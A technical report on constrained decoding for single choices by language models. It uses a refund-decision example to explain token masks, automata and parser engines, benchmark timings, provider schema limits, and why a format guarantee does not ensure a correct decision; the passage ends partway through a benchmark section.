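# Constrained decoding for single decisions by language models, and its limits for safety

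## What an atomic decision is and how its output can be restricted

Constrained decoding generates text with a language model while blocking, at each step, every token that would break a required format. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and produces. The format can be loose, such as any valid data in a given notation, or as tight as a list of three permitted words. Engineers also call the method structured decoding or guided decoding, and an introduction by vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, uses these names interchangeably.

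The method matters most when the model's answer goes to a program rather than a human reader. For example, an online shop's software can handle a refund request in three ways: pay the money, refuse, or queue the case for staff. A language model reads the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, and must answer "approve", "deny" or "escalate".

If the model can write freely, it might answer "Happy to help! I'd approve this one." A program that checks whether the whole reply is "approve" would find no match. If the developer loosens the test to look for "approve" anywhere in the reply, that message passes, but so does "I would not approve this", and the shop would pay out even though the model refused. The misspelling "aprove" fails both tests. "Probably approve, unless the parcel is still in transit" passes the looser test, but the program ignores the condition. In *Introducing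 System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) argues more generally that software has to parse and validate generated text before using it, because the text can be anything. Almeida founded TypeSafe AI, which sells an alternative, but the argument holds regardless of the product's merits.

### One choice, one model, one call

An atomic decision is one choice that one model makes in one call. In this report, the model chooses from options that the developer has listed beforehand. It may label a message, send a case to billing or shipping, or name the next action for a program to carry out. The refund answer is an atomic decision because the model receives one request and returns one of three words, which the shop's software then acts on.

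The developer decides how much to include in a single choice. "Approve" combines the judgements that the customer wants a refund, that the policy covers the case, and that nothing looks fraudulent. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) recounts a customer-support example from TypeSafe in which the model estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a chain of two atomic decisions. The model first decides whether the customer is requesting a refund. If its confidence is above, say, 85 percent, the program has it choose the form of repayment from "refund", "store credit" and "unclear". The model keeps no memory between calls, so the developer's code has to contain all the logic that connects the two answers.

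The alternative is deliberation, in which one model, or several exchanging messages, write out reasoning before the answer. In the simplest case, a single model writes a few paragraphs about the purchase date and the policy, then answers "deny". This can still be a single call ending in one choice, but the model now has its written reasoning in context when it chooses, and the customer waits while it writes.

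A multi-step agent is a model working in a loop. It might look up the order, read the result, search for and read earlier claims by the same customer, and then issue or refuse the refund. Each turn of the loop contains an atomic decision about what to do next, and a mistake in an early turn can carry into later ones. In a discussion among agents, one model might argue for the customer and another for the shop, while a third rules on the exchange. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of generation methods, uses the term "meta-generation" for programs that build on model calls in this way. Its example for a mathematics problem is a program that generates several solution paths, evaluates them with a calculator and selects the most common answer.

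Developers often combine atomic decisions with deliberation. According to *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026), TypeSafe expects a text-writing model to handle a complex task and explain it, while a faster model makes the small, recurring decisions inside an automated workflow.

### Tokens, probabilities and the forward pass

A language model works from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Software cuts the input into tokens from this list and runs the model over them once. That single run is a forward pass, and it gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

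p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Z

Here s(v) is the score of token v, and Z is the sum of exp(s) over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. As Welleck and colleagues write it, the probability of a complete answer is therefore the probability of the first token given the input, times that of the second given the input and the first, and so on to the end.

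Suppose the first-token probabilities after the refund request are 0.40 for "I", 0.25 for "approve", 0.15 for "escalate", 0.10 for "deny", and 0.10 spread over everything else. (The numbers are invented, and each option is a single token for simplicity.) Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, here "I", and the reply continues with something like "I'm sorry to hear that your order arrived damaged". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request could get different answers, with about a quarter of runs beginning with "approve" and a tenth with "deny".

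Greedy choice picks the most probable token at each step, and Welleck and colleagues note that it need not find the most probable answer overall. For example, a shop might have the options "deny", "store credit" and "store exchange". "Deny" has probability 0.45, and the token "store" has 0.55, split into 0.30 for credit and 0.25 for exchange. Greedy choice picks "store" and then "credit", although "deny" is the most probable of the three options.

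### JSON and schemas

Programs seldom exchange bare words. They mostly use JSON, a text notation that puts named fields and their values inside curly braces. The shop's answer in JSON would be `{"decision": "approve"}`. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have, and developers usually write it in a companion notation called JSON Schema:

```json
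{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["approve", "deny", "escalate"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a closed list of values. An output fits this schema only if it has a single field, "decision", whose value is one of the three words. `{"decision": "maybe"}` is valid JSON but breaks the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) acknowledges that the "JSON mode" the company introduced in 2023 made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee a match with any particular schema.

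### Four ways to get a usable answer

The simplest approach is to write "Reply with one word: approve, deny or escalate" into the prompt, perhaps with examples. This usually works, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the software still draws each token from the whole vocabulary. The vLLM project makes the same point about prompts that include a sample of the desired JSON. Training a model on the task makes a valid answer more likely but still doesn't guarantee one. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored below 40 percent, while a 2024 model that the company had trained to understand such schemas reached 93 percent. Those schemas were far harder than a list of three words, and the models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would give an invalid answer in the refund example.

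Developers who can't accept occasional malformed replies can use a validator to compare each reply with the schema, and have the program resend the request if the reply doesn't match. The shop's software then never acts on a malformed answer, but the number of calls has no upper limit. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of calls is 1/p and the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k. When p is 93 percent, the average is about 1.08 calls, and roughly one request in 2,900 still has no usable answer after three attempts. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a rambling customer message that draws a rambling reply once will probably do so again. The developer therefore also needs a rule for giving up, such as sending the case to staff.

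A token mask is the list of allowed and forbidden tokens at one generation step. Before picking each token, the software uses the schema and the text so far to work out which tokens may follow, and sets the probability of all others to zero. With the invented numbers above and a bare list of three words, the mask removes "I" and everything else outside the list, so greedy choice picks "approve". For the JSON version, the mask changes as the text grows. An opening brace is allowed at the start, while after `{"decision": "` only tokens that begin one of the three words are allowed. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), masking works with any rule for picking tokens, including greedy choice and sampling. With masking on, OpenAI's score on the same test rose from 93 percent to 100 percent.

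A completed answer is then guaranteed to fit the schema, so OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, says that developers don't need to validate the format or retry when it is wrong. But the mask does not enforce the refund policy. If the policy allows thirty days and the customer bought the item two years ago, `{"decision": "approve"}` still passes every check in the schema. Such an output is valid but wrong, meaning that it satisfies the schema but is an incorrect or harmful decision. OpenAI's announcement also warns that a model can still make mistakes within the values of a JSON object.

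The fourth approach generates no text. The software gives the model all the text before the answer, runs one forward pass and reads the probabilities of the listed options. In the invented case these are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.50 for "approve", 0.30 for "escalate" and 0.20 for "deny". Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, describes a similar method that works with an ordinary language model. The developer fills in the opening of the JSON answer in advance, and the model produces a single token, restricted to the choices. This avoids separate forward passes for braces, quotation marks and field names. If an option is longer than one token, Goedecke suggests representing it with a single token, such as a number.

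A decision model, also called a System One model, turns this into a product that returns probabilities over supplied options without writing text. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, says that TypeSafe's model Jev accepts three kinds of question: yes-or-no statements, choices from a list, and scores along a scale. The answer always comes from the developer's list, and the program receives a probability for each option instead of a single word. In the refund example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 yield "approve" under greedy choice, and so do probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, but a careful shop would want to treat the two cases differently.

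The format does not guarantee that those numbers are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Willison adds that such a model gives no reasons, so a developer who wonders why it marked a message as spam has only the number to go on. TypeSafe advertises Jev as unable to hallucinate. Goedecke calls this a semantic dodge, because a model that must name the colour of the sky from a list can still pick "red". Goedecke is right. Restricting the options prevents the model from inventing a fourth answer to the refund request, but the model can still choose the wrong one of the three, which is the error that costs the shop money.

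### From query parsers to decision models

Researchers first used these restrictions where a single misplaced symbol ruins the output. In 2021 Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau published PICARD, which helps language models write valid database queries. It turns the most probable next tokens into text and validates them, according to *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024). Outlines, which Willard and Louf introduced in 2023, builds an index of permitted tokens instead. Outside developers could not apply these restrictions to commercial models whose token probabilities were private, so the providers had to do it. OpenAI began enforcing schemas in August 2024 and credited Outlines and other open-source libraries. TypeSafe released Jev in mid-September 2026. OpenAI announced its competing Decisions API on 29 September and opened it to every customer in October, according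 to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*. Microsoft also announced a decision model that month. Mynavi News' *Google、判断・分類向け「Gemini Decisions API」公開* (2026) reports that Google followed on 11 November with a service that answers up to 1,000 questions in one request.

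## Turning a schema into token masks

Most of the preparation for a token mask happens once, before generation starts. The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which strings are allowed, and turns the grammar into an automaton or a parser that can check text piece by piece. At each generation step, it builds the mask from the current state of the automaton or parser, then updates the state with the chosen token.

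### From schema to automaton

A JSON schema describes data, while a grammar spells out text character by character. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, a post that the Guidance project published in June 2025, show how their engine llguidance translates a schema for a postal address into grammar rules. The same translation applied to the refund schema gives something like this:

```
start:  "{" "\"decision\"" ":" choice "}"
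choice: "\"approve\"" | "\"deny\"" | "\"escalate\""
```

The vertical bar means "or", and the backslashes mark quotation marks that belong to the output. Another rule, omitted here, allows spaces and line breaks between the parts.

Neither rule refers to itself, so the software can flatten the grammar into a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. Without the JSON wrapping, the expression for the refund decision is `approve|deny|escalate`. The software then converts the expression into a finite automaton, as *SGLang* (2023) describes. A finite automaton is a graph with a fixed number of states, one of which is the start. Each character read moves the automaton along an edge to the next state. Some states are accepting, meaning the text may end there. An automaton that reads the three words letter by letter needs at most twenty states: the start, seven for "approve", four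 for "deny" and eight for "escalate".

Some states may be dead ends. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if a path leads from it to an accepting state. A token is valid if reading all its characters takes the automaton to a live state. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, give a definition that covers any grammar and includes the special token that ends the text. If x is the text so far and L is the set of all complete strings that the grammar permits, then:

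- mask(v) = 1 for an ordinary token v if some continuation y exists such that x followed by v and y is in L, and 0 otherwise;
- mask(end) = 1 for the end-of-text token if x is already in L, and 0 otherwise.

The continuation y may be empty. The software only has to establish that a continuation exists, not find the best one or one that the model would be likely to write.

### The refund options, token by token

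Suppose a model has just nine ordinary tokens, "app", "approve", "rove", "de", "deny", "ny", "esc", "alate" and "{", plus the end-of-text token. With this vocabulary, the automaton can stop between tokens in only five places, if the three finished words count as one state:

| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| nothing | app, approve, de, deny, esc |
| app | rove |
| de | ny |
| esc | alate |
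| approve, deny or escalate | end-of-text |

The token "{" never appears in the right-hand column because none of the three words contains a brace. The token "rove" is forbidden at the start, but it is the only token allowed after "app". After "de", only "ny" is allowed, and "deny" is forbidden because it would produce "dedeny".

Real vocabularies contain a token for every byte, as Moskal and colleagues explain, so a real model could also continue "de" with "n" and then "y". These short tokens prevent a failure that could occur with the toy vocabulary. If the toy vocabulary lacked "ny", the automaton would still be in a live state after "de", because the letters n and y would complete "deny", but the model would have no tokens to write them with.

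Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the first token (again invented): 0.50 for "{", 0.20 for "approve", 0.10 for "deny", 0.08 for "esc", 0.05 each for "app" and "de", and 0.02 for everything else. The software applies the mask by setting the scores of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity. The five allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.48, so "approve" now gets 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42, and "de" gets about 0.10. If the software samples "de", it moves the automaton to the state after "de" and runs the model again. The new mask allows only "ny", which gets probability 1 even if the model would otherwise have written "decline". Forced steps like this can change how likely each answer is overall. The automaton then reaches an accepting state, where the end-of-text token is the only choice, and generation stops with "deny".

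### Building the index in advance

The slow way to build a mask is to try every token in the vocabulary at every step. This is manageable with nine tokens, but Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Gemma 3 about 262,000. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) moves this work to before generation. For each token, the method finds every state of the automaton that can read the token's first character, then tries to read the rest of the token from there. If it succeeds, it adds the token to the starting state's list of allowed tokens.

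Two of the nine tokens in the refund example illustrate this. The token "alate" begins with "a", which the automaton can read at the start (as in "approve"), after "esc", and after "escal". The walk from the start fails at "l". The walk from "escal" also fails at "l", because the letter after "escala" in "escalate" is "t". Only the walk from "esc" gets through all five letters, so "alate" goes only on the list for "esc". The token "ny" can start only after "de", and that walk succeeds.

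When the model runs, the software tracks the current state and looks up that state's list of allowed tokens. Willard and Louf say a lookup takes O(1) time on average, so it doesn't slow down as the vocabulary grows, whereas trying every token takes O(N) time for N tokens. The lists take memory to store and time to build. For a slightly extended Python grammar, Willard and Louf's unoptimised index took about 50 megabytes.

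One of their demonstrations also shows that an automaton checks only the format of an answer. They asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, what year Noam Chomsky was born, and allowed only "19" followed by two digits. The model answered 1952, which fit the pattern but was wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

Building the index can become a bottleneck on a shared server. When vLLM used Outlines, the library that implements this method, compiling an automaton for each request noticeably delayed the first token. Because the whole batch of requests waited while the engine computed masks, one customer's complicated schema could delay everyone else's answers. This matters much less for a refund service that sends the same schema every time, because the software can build the index once and keep it.

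### Why nested JSON needs a stack

A finite automaton is enough for the refund schema and any other schema with a fixed maximum nesting depth. It isn't enough for JSON in general, because lists can be nested to any depth and each opening bracket needs its own closing bracket.

A finite automaton cannot check that brackets are balanced at every nesting depth, because it has a fixed number of states. Suppose it has 100 states, and consider the texts made of 0 to 100 opening brackets. There are 101 of these texts, so at least two must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with 3 and 7 brackets. From then on, the automaton treats them identically. If it accepts three closing brackets after the first text, it must also accept them after the second, even though four brackets are still open. An automaton with more states has the same problem at a greater depth.

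A pushdown automaton keeps track of nesting with a stack, a list on which the software adds and removes items only at the top. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a collection of small finite automata, one for each grammar rule. When one list contains another, the software puts its current position in the outer list's rule on the stack and starts the rule for the inner list. When the inner list closes, the software takes that position off the stack and continues with the outer list. Grammars that a pushdown automaton can handle are called context-free, and their rules may refer to each other and to themselves. They cover JSON, the database query language SQL, and the basic syntax of many programming languages.

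A refund service, for example, would need this if the answer had to list the returned items and an item could be a bundle containing further bundles. The software can prepare a mask for each state of a finite automaton because the number of states is fixed. A pushdown automaton also has a stack that can grow without limit, so the software cannot list every possible stack and prepare a mask for each.

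Many engines instead use an Earley parser, a method Jay Earley published in 1970. It keeps a list of partly matched rules, each with a marker showing how far the match has got. After `{"decision":`, for instance, the parser would record that the rule for the whole object has matched as far as the colon and that one of the three choices must come next. If the text so far fits several rules, the parser keeps them all until later text eliminates some. In the worst case, parsing time grows with the cube of the text's length, but parsing is much faster for many practical grammars.

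### How current engines cut the cost

Dong and colleagues found that most tokens can be checked without the whole stack. Suppose the model is in the middle of a JSON string. The token "refund" continues the string whatever surrounds it, so the engine can approve it in advance. But the token `"}`, a quotation mark and a closing brace, ends the string and then closes an object. Its validity depends on whether the string was inside an object or a list, which only the stack records.

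For each position in the grammar, XGrammar sorts tokens beforehand into those it can always accept, those it can always reject and those that depend on the stack. With the Llama 3.1 vocabulary and a grammar for general JSON, at most 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens depended on the stack. The engine then worked out which characters could follow the end of each rule and used this to reject most of the remaining tokens early, leaving 120 to check during generation. In the paper's breakdown, a basic pushdown automaton took 65.8 milliseconds per token. Merging redundant nodes cut this to 38.3 milliseconds, and storing the prechecked tokens cut it to 0.154. Two further improvements to the grammar cut it to 0.018 milliseconds.

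A mask depends only on the text so far, so the CPU can compute it while the GPU runs the model's forward pass. As long as the mask is ready before the model's scores, it adds almost no time. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model handling a single request, Dong and colleagues measured 6.3 milliseconds per token with a JSON schema enforced and 6.2 without.

XGrammar's weakness was the time it took to compile a grammar before generating the first token. An agent's request might list dozens of tools, each with its own schema, and the next request might list different ones. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *XGrammar-2* that the original engine took more than 1,000 milliseconds to compile such grammars, while its successor took about 10. XGrammar-2 replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, builds most masks only when generation reaches the relevant state, and reuses the parts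 that different schemas share.

Schemas often cap the length of a string or list, and a simple translation turns a limit of 500 characters into hundreds of nearly identical states. In the XGrammar-2 tests on a large collection of JSON schemas, compressing these repetitions reduced average preparation time from 535 milliseconds to about 5, though most of that gain came from a few extreme schemas. If a developer adds a "reason" field of up to 500 characters to the refund answer, the limit may take longer to prepare than the list of three decisions, depending on the engine.

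Llguidance does almost all its work during generation. It separates the lexer, a fast component that recognises small units such as strings and numbers, from a slower Earley parser that checks how they fit together. The parser handles between 0.1 and 1 percent of token checks. The engine also arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch. In the toy vocabulary, "app", "approve" and "alate" all begin with "a". Since "a" can't follow "de", the engine discards all three tokens after one check. It tests the other opening characters in the same way, and only "n" works. It then checks "y", for a total of seven character checks. The savings are far greater with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

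A tree saves little work when nearly every token is allowed, as in the middle of a free-text string, so llguidance prepares large groups of harmless tokens in advance and admits a whole group if the current rule allows it. Moskal and colleagues measured about two million masks from MaskBench, a test set of difficult JSON schemas. Nearly 45 percent of the masks allowed at most 2 percent of the vocabulary and took 28 microseconds on average. Another 54 percent allowed most of the vocabulary and could use the prepared groups, averaging 61 microseconds. The remaining 1.6 percent took about a quarter of the total time. Overall, each mask took about 50 microseconds on average, and startup took about 2 milliseconds.

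### Parser Stack Classification

In August 2026, Li, Dong and colleagues showed in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* how to prepare masks even for tokens whose validity depends on the stack. There are infinitely many possible stacks, but a finite automaton can recognise the ones on which a given token is valid. For `"}`, these are roughly the stacks with a string directly inside an object at the top and anything below. The method builds such an automaton for every token, then merges them into one. During generation, the software runs the merged automaton over the stack once and uses its final state to look up a finished mask for the whole vocabulary.

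The paper compares average mask times per token, in microseconds, for several engines. These are the results with the Llama 3 vocabulary:

| Engine | JSON schemas | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26,258 | 309,514 | 324,664 |
| llguidance | 73 | 1,352 | 826 |
| Parser Stack Classification | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The paper reports an overall speedup over llguidance of about 30 times on JSON schemas and 300 to 700 times on programming languages. The tests used 1,000 schemas and 1,000 program samples per language, and ran on a single processor thread. Every engine processed the same prepared text, so differences in model output could not affect the times. The times exclude copying the mask to the graphics processor and applying it.

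The new method gets its speed from preprocessing. Preparing one JSON schema took an average of 28 seconds for Llama 3 and 53 for Gemma 3, and used 3 to 6 gibibytes of memory. Preparing SQL took up to 1.3 hours and 255 gibibytes. The result can be reused only if the grammar and vocabulary stay the same. The method also needs a deterministic grammar, one in which the parser never has more than one possible move. Most programming languages and JSON schemas can meet this condition, but some grammars that an Earley parser handles cannot.

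On JSON schemas with Llama 3, the method saves about 70 microseconds per token compared with llguidance, so it makes up for 28 seconds of preparation after roughly 400,000 tokens. At five tokens per refund answer, that is 80,000 requests. A schema with one field and three values should compile faster than the average test schema, which would lower the number of requests needed. The paper's own estimate of the break-even point is 20 to 40 seconds of total decoding time, on models with at most about a billion parameters.

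The saving becomes noticeable when the server handles many requests at once. For a single request to a model that needs 6 milliseconds per token, 73 microseconds is about 1 percent of that time, and the mask computation overlaps with the forward pass. With 256 simultaneous requests on one processor thread, 73 microseconds per request adds up to nearly 19 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds at 2.3 microseconds per request. Moskal and colleagues give the usual time budget for a mask as 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the batch size, the number of processor cores and the speed of the model.

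Published times vary so widely that a developer shouldn't choose an engine based on any one table. XGrammar took under 40 microseconds per token on JSON in its developers' tests, but 26,258 microseconds in the August 2026 comparison. XGrammar-2's developers measured more than 1,000 microseconds for llguidance on one tool-calling format, while llguidance's own developers report an average of 50 on their schemas. Each team's engine does well in that team's tests, though different workloads probably explain much of the gap. Moskal and colleagues found that XGrammar needed less than 8 microseconds for half the masks they tried, but tens or hundreds of milliseconds when its preparation didn't suit the schema. A few such cases are enough to raise an average sharply. Timing a few engines on the actual schema, with a realistic number of simultaneous requests, is a better guide.

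Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, found that XGrammar-2 added little delay on JSON schemas but made generation two to nine times slower on C++ and a modified version of Python. Their method, CFGzip, groups tokens that are interchangeable under the grammar, so the engine checks only one token per group. For example, "parcel" and "invoice" are equally acceptable inside a free-text string. CFGzip reduced Llama's 128,256 tokens to about 255 groups on average for JSON schemas and to 3,095 for C++. Grouping took less than two seconds in every test and doesn't change which tokens the engine allows.

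### When tokens and grammar symbols don't line up

A grammar divides text into symbols such as a brace, a quotation mark or a word, but a model's tokens often don't line up with these symbols. Moskal and colleagues give the example of `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`, which the Llama tokenizer splits into twelve tokens. The first is `{"`, a brace and a quotation mark. Another is `":"`, which contains the quotation mark that ends a field name, the colon, and the quotation mark that begins the value.

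*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls these bridge tokens. An engine that checks only one grammar symbol at a time will block them, even though the resulting text would be valid. The model can still write a brace and then a quotation mark as separate tokens, but its training data rarely split text that way, so it may then produce odd spacing or text it wouldn't otherwise have written.

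To rule this out, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define a constrained decoding method as minimally invasive if the constrained model can still generate every valid output that the unconstrained model can generate for a prompt. Their algorithm, DOMINO, works out in advance which sequences of whole and partial grammar symbols each token could cover. During generation, a parser removes the sequences that don't fit the current text. A setting controls how many symbols ahead the algorithm looks, and it finds every bridge token only when this lookahead is unlimited.

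In the DOMINO study, Mistral 7B answered 400 school mathematics problems, writing its reasoning and answers as JSON. It solved 41.5 percent without constraints. Accuracy fell to 30.8 percent with an engine that blocked bridge tokens, and to 10 percent when the engine looked one symbol further, apparently because the model still lacked some of its usual tokens and fell into unnatural spacing. With full lookahead, accuracy was 41.8 percent. That is only about one problem more than without constraints, so DOMINO preserved accuracy rather than improving it. Mistral 7B and the Llama 2 model in the same study are both old, and newer models may cope better with unusual token boundaries. The result is still a good reason to check how an engine treats bridge tokens before blaming the schema for a loss of accuracy.

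For an atomic decision, token misalignment is often most likely at the boundary between the prompt and the answer. Suppose a developer fills in `{"decision":` and lets the model continue. In the Llama example above, the tokenizer uses `":"` before a text value and `":` before the number 42. A prompt that stops after the colon therefore ends in the token that normally comes before a number, which can mislead the model when the answer should be text. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's output to begin with the removed characters, so the model can choose `":"` itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this repairs only the boundaries where fixed text meets generated text. Fixed text elsewhere keeps the tokens the software gave it.

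### Skipping the forward pass

After "de" in the toy example, only "ny" is allowed, so the software can append it without running the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, measure how much freedom a series of masks leaves by adding up log₂ of the number of allowed tokens at each step. For "de", "ny" and end-of-text, this gives log₂ 5 + log₂ 1 + log₂ 1, or about 2.3 bits, all from the first step. A program that needs only the decision can stop after "de", since it can only lead to "deny".

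The saving is larger in JSON, where braces, field names and quotation marks are often fixed. *SGLang* describes a compressed automaton for faster decoding, and vLLM's developers use the name "jump-forward decoding" for adding a run of known tokens at once. The model must still process the added tokens before it makes its next choice, but it can process many in one forward pass, whereas generating them takes one pass each. When vLLM's developers published their introduction, vLLM could change the scores for only the next token, so it couldn't yet jump ahead.

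With a real vocabulary, however, fixed text can still allow more than one next token. If the output must begin with `{"decision"`, the first token could be `{` or `{"`. To jump ahead, the software has to choose how to split the text, and a poor choice brings back the boundary problem. In the mathematics test, inserting fixed JSON templates with the Guidance library lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 41.5 to 34.5 percent and saved no time. On a task of finding names in text, the same approach doubled Mistral's speed but cut accuracy from 21 to 9.8 percent.

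DOMINO avoids this by checking the guess against the model. It counts how often the model produced each token in each grammar state, proposes several likely tokens at once, and checks them all in one forward pass. If the model would have produced a different token, DOMINO discards the rest of the proposal. On the mathematics problems, this made Mistral 7B 1.77 times as fast as it was without constraints. For less predictable text, DOMINO can instead first check the token the model would produce without a mask, and compute the full mask only if that token is invalid. For free-form JSON, this left an overhead of about 4 percent.

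### Choosing a regular expression, a schema or a full grammar

For a single refund decision, the shop needs only the regular expression `approve|deny|escalate`. Regular expressions also suit order numbers, dates and other short patterns without open-ended nesting. Such a pattern compiles into a small automaton, and a developer can list its states by hand, as above, to see exactly which answers are possible. But long patterns are hard to read, and adding a second or third field to the answer soon makes a pattern long.

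A JSON schema is the better choice once the answer has several fields, such as a decision, a refund amount and a policy clause. Other software can read the result directly, and most of the engineering described here has gone into making schema enforcement fast. In the Parser Stack Classification paper, a Llama model with a billion parameters produced the correct object for 55.6 percent of requests without constraints, 56.6 percent when the engine enforced only general JSON syntax, and 68.7 percent when it enforced the exact schema. For a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, the corresponding figures were 28.3, 29.3 and 56.6 percent. The comparison suggests that guaranteeing valid JSON alone achieves very little. Larger models probably have less to gain from an exact schema because they make fewer mistakes with field names and types.

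A full grammar is worth the effort when the output is a program or a database query, or when it mixes free text with fixed structure. One of llguidance's examples allows a passage of reasoning, followed by either a JSON address or a fixed refusal sentence. A shop could use the same design to let the model reason before it chooses one of the three words. Research engines such as Hua and colleagues' can add rules while the model is writing. But a developer who writes a grammar has to test it, because a missing rule silently removes valid answers. The August 2026 comparison found that an SQL grammar from earlier research had no rule for "NOT" in conditions, so a model that followed it could not have written some ordinary queries.

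## What the format guarantee covers and when it fails

Constrained decoding guarantees that the output belongs to L, the language of the grammar, if two conditions hold. The engine must be exact, meaning that its masks allow precisely the tokens the grammar allows, and generation must finish, meaning that the model stops by choosing the end-of-text token. For the bare refund decision, L contains only "approve", "deny" and "escalate".

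The guarantee follows from the definition of a mask. The mask allows an ordinary token only if the resulting text can still be completed to a string in L. It allows the end-of-text token only if the text is already in L, so a model that stops by choosing this token has produced a permitted string.

The proof does not depend on the customer's message, the refund policy or the quality of the model. A model that picked among the allowed tokens at random would satisfy the guarantee as fully as the best model. Zhang and colleagues therefore call it a guarantee about the decoding procedure, and it does not cover whether decoding terminates or what the output means.

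### Output that stops early or never ends

Developers usually cap the number of tokens in a response. If the cap cuts a response off after `{"decision": "appr`, the text is still the beginning of a valid answer, so the first step of the proof holds, but no JSON parser will accept it. OpenAI marks such a response as incomplete. According to Anthropic's documentation, the stop reason is `max_tokens` and developers should retry with a higher limit. OpenAI's content filter can also stop a response partway.

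The program should check this status before it reads the text, because a truncated answer can look complete. If the shop used bare words for the options "refund" and "refund-half", a response that hit the cap after "refund" would look like an instruction to pay the full amount. In JSON, the missing quotation mark and brace would reveal the problem, unless the developer uses a tool that repairs broken JSON by adding them.

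Some grammars also let generation run forever. JSON permits any amount of white space between its parts, so a model can write spaces until it reaches the token cap, even though every mask is correct. OpenAI warns that its older JSON mode may produce endless white space if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. Free-text strings and lists without a maximum length can also run until the cap. If the model samples its tokens and the probability of closing a string never falls below ε, the string closes after at most 1/ε tokens on average. This probability has no such minimum when a model is stuck in a repetition, and greedy decoding can repeat a phrase until the cap.

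A large enough token cap prevents truncation in the refund decision. The longest of the three words has eight letters and every token adds at least one, so a cap of nine tokens, including end-of-text, always leaves room for the full answer. The JSON version with fixed spacing has at most 24 characters, so a cap of 25 is enough.

### Schema features that providers reject or ignore

Suppose the shop adds a refund amount to its schema, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 200. OpenAI enforces both limits, except on fine-tuned models, and Google's documentation lists both as supported. Anthropic supports neither, and a request that contains them returns an error.

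Most of Anthropic's software libraries handle this by moving the limits from the schema into the field's description, where the model can read them. The mask then enforces only that the amount is a number, so a refund of 5,000 would pass. Some library functions check the reply against the original schema afterwards and would catch the error. A developer who uses only the function that simplifies the schema has to write that check.

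Each provider has further restrictions. OpenAI makes every field mandatory and limits a schema to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request and doesn't support recursive schemas, so the shop couldn't describe bundles that contain bundles. Google may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of listed values. An option such as "store credit" might come back as "store Credit", with no error and a normal stop reason. A program that looks for an exact match would not recognise it. The change typically affects a word that follows a space, so a single word such as "approve" is at less risk. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values.

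A rejected schema does less damage than an ignored limit, because the developer finds out on the first call, but it leaves the developer with no guarantee at all. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extracted data from 35 PDFs. When the schema was only part of the prompt, 51 percent of 210 attempts gave valid output. With the providers' structured modes, the figure fell to 37 percent. One reason was that all three providers rejected the schema for résumés, for which 26 of 42 attempts had succeeded with the prompt alone. The schemas had between 12 and 369 fields and the models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about a one-field decision today.

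### Engines that allow too much or too little

An engine can also accept a schema and enforce it wrongly. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls an engine under-constrained if it allows outputs that the schema forbids, and over-constrained if it blocks outputs that the schema permits. An under-constrained engine breaks the guarantee, but a validator can catch the invalid output. An over-constrained engine produces only valid outputs, so a validator can't detect the fault. If the engine blocked "escalate", for example, doubtful refund requests would all come back as "approve" or "deny". The engine developer .txt calls such false rejections a silent error, because they lower accuracy without any visible sign.

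JSONSchemaBench contains 9,558 schemas from real software, including function definitions, GitHub projects and configuration files. Geng and colleagues used it in January 2025 to test four open-source engines and the structured output modes of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. With the open-source engines, a Llama model with a billion parameters generated one answer per schema, with a limit of 40 seconds to compile the grammar and another 40 to generate the answer.

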